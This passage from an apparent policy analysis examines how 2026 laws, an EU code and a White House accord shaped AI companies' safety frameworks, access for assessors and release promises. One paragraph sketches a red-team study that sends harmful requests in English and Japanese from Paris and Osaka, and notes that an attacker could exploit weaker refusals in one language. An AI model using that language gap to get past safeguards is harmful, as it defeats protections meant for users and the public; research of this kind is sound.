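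The soft-law part remains loose. Signatories must hire auditors and, by 31 December, set up an internal safety team, but as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. European law probably mattered less here, since the EU's code calls for outside evaluation of models in most cases but doesn't call for companies to give evaluators desks and laptops.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

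Several possible causes arrived within ten weeks of each other in 2026, just before the companies opened up to assessors.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face intrusion | Incident |
| July | Illinois requires annual independent audits from 2028 | Strict law |
| 2 August | The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models | Strict law |
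| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal information requests | Strict law |
| By 12 September | Anthropic, then OpenAI, promise access | Competition |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Soft law at home |

The effect of each event is hard to estimate without many developers that faced the events in different orders. Only five of the nine companies in the index have published frameworks, and all five are American. The same laws reach all five at about the same time, so comparing them can't show what any of them would have done without those laws.

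The US government also makes it harder to tell why companies change their safety practices. It organised the accord, suspended models and influenced which foreign institutes could test them. When American companies make the same change at the same time, they may be responding to pressure from Washington even if they give another reason. Chinese developers are a poor comparison group because they differ in home government, language and disclosure habits as well as in the foreign laws they face.

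Company practice also shapes laws. Lawmakers in California and Europe drew on frameworks that companies had already written, so a match between law and practice may only mean that the law copied the practice. Companies also act before a law applies, so a developer that improved its testing in 2025 because it expected fines in 2026 would seem to have acted voluntarily. Meanwhile, every company and government was reacting to the same increasingly dangerous models.

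### Comparisons that would help

In a crude comparison, signing the EU's code does not predict how companies' framework grades changed between the two latest indexes. Meta refused to sign, and its grade rose one step. Among the signatories, Anthropic's grade rose a step, OpenAI's stayed the same and Google DeepMind's fell a step. The grade of xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, also fell a step. The lack of a pattern is unsurprising, because the AI Act binds Meta too.

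Comparing how companies handle a single risk is more informative than comparing their grades. The EU's code covers harmful manipulation, but California's law does not. Google DeepMind, which signed the code, added manipulation to its framework, while Meta, which did not sign, ran no evaluations for it, according to the Future of Life Institute. This is consistent with the code having an effect, but two companies are far too few to rule out other explanations. A researcher could extend the comparison to every developer and check whether the companies also changed their models after testing.

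Testing the same model in Europe and Japan would show what Japan gets from European rules. A researcher could open ordinary accounts in Paris and Osaka in the same week and send the same harmful requests from each, in English and in Japanese. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model refuses 98% of the English requests and 90% of the Japanese ones in both cities. The gap would then be in the model, and an attacker in Paris could use it by writing in Japanese. If the model instead refused 98% in Paris and 90% in Osaka in both languages, the developer would have set weaker safeguards for Japan. The researcher could also record whether each account required proof of identity and how quickly it was closed.

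A third comparison is between developers' practices before and after January 2026, when California began requiring summaries of risks from internal use. If developers first began assessing internal models around then, California's rule would be the most likely cause, because the EU's position on internal use is unsettled. But the state receives the summaries in confidence, so an outside researcher would need its help.

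### The floor and the ceiling

A law can raise the standard of the least careful company while the most careful one does less than before. Suppose three companies have safety levels of 9, 5 and 1 on an invented scale. A new law sets a minimum of 4, and the most careful company, worried about its rivals, drops to 6. The levels are now 6, 5 and 4, and the total is still 15.

The change improves safety if an attacker can choose among the three models, because the weakest safeguards then matter most, but it is a loss if the most careful company was inventing methods that everyone later used.

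There is limited evidence so far that laws have raised minimum safety standards. Meta's grade rose from an F in 2024 to a D+ in 2026, with a fuller framework as legal deadlines approached. But xAI's grade fell to an F in 2026, even though the EU's and California's rules cover the company. Reviewers found that xAI's framework doesn't connect crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release. California's law largely lets companies write their own methods, so a framework without that connection may still comply. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no framework, and no Western regulator has yet made them write one.

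The strongest frontier safety practices have improved in some ways and weakened in others. Promises to pause have weakened, but assessors now have more insight into the leading companies than ever before. This new transparency is partly a result of legal requirements. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the same information that California and the EU's code already require companies to give the authorities, though Anthropic goes further by publishing the reports.

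No company has said that it weakened a promise because a law already covered the subject. But now that Anthropic has dropped its implied promise to pause, law matters more as a restraint on releases. As a signatory of the EU's code, Anthropic must still decide that a model's remaining risk is acceptable before it goes ahead, although it writes the criteria itself. This duty is certain to cover only the models Anthropic sells in Europe, whereas the old promise covered every model it trained, including those it kept in-house. Japan has no such duty of its own, so it now depends more on the European rule and on Anthropic continuing to sell the same model in both places.
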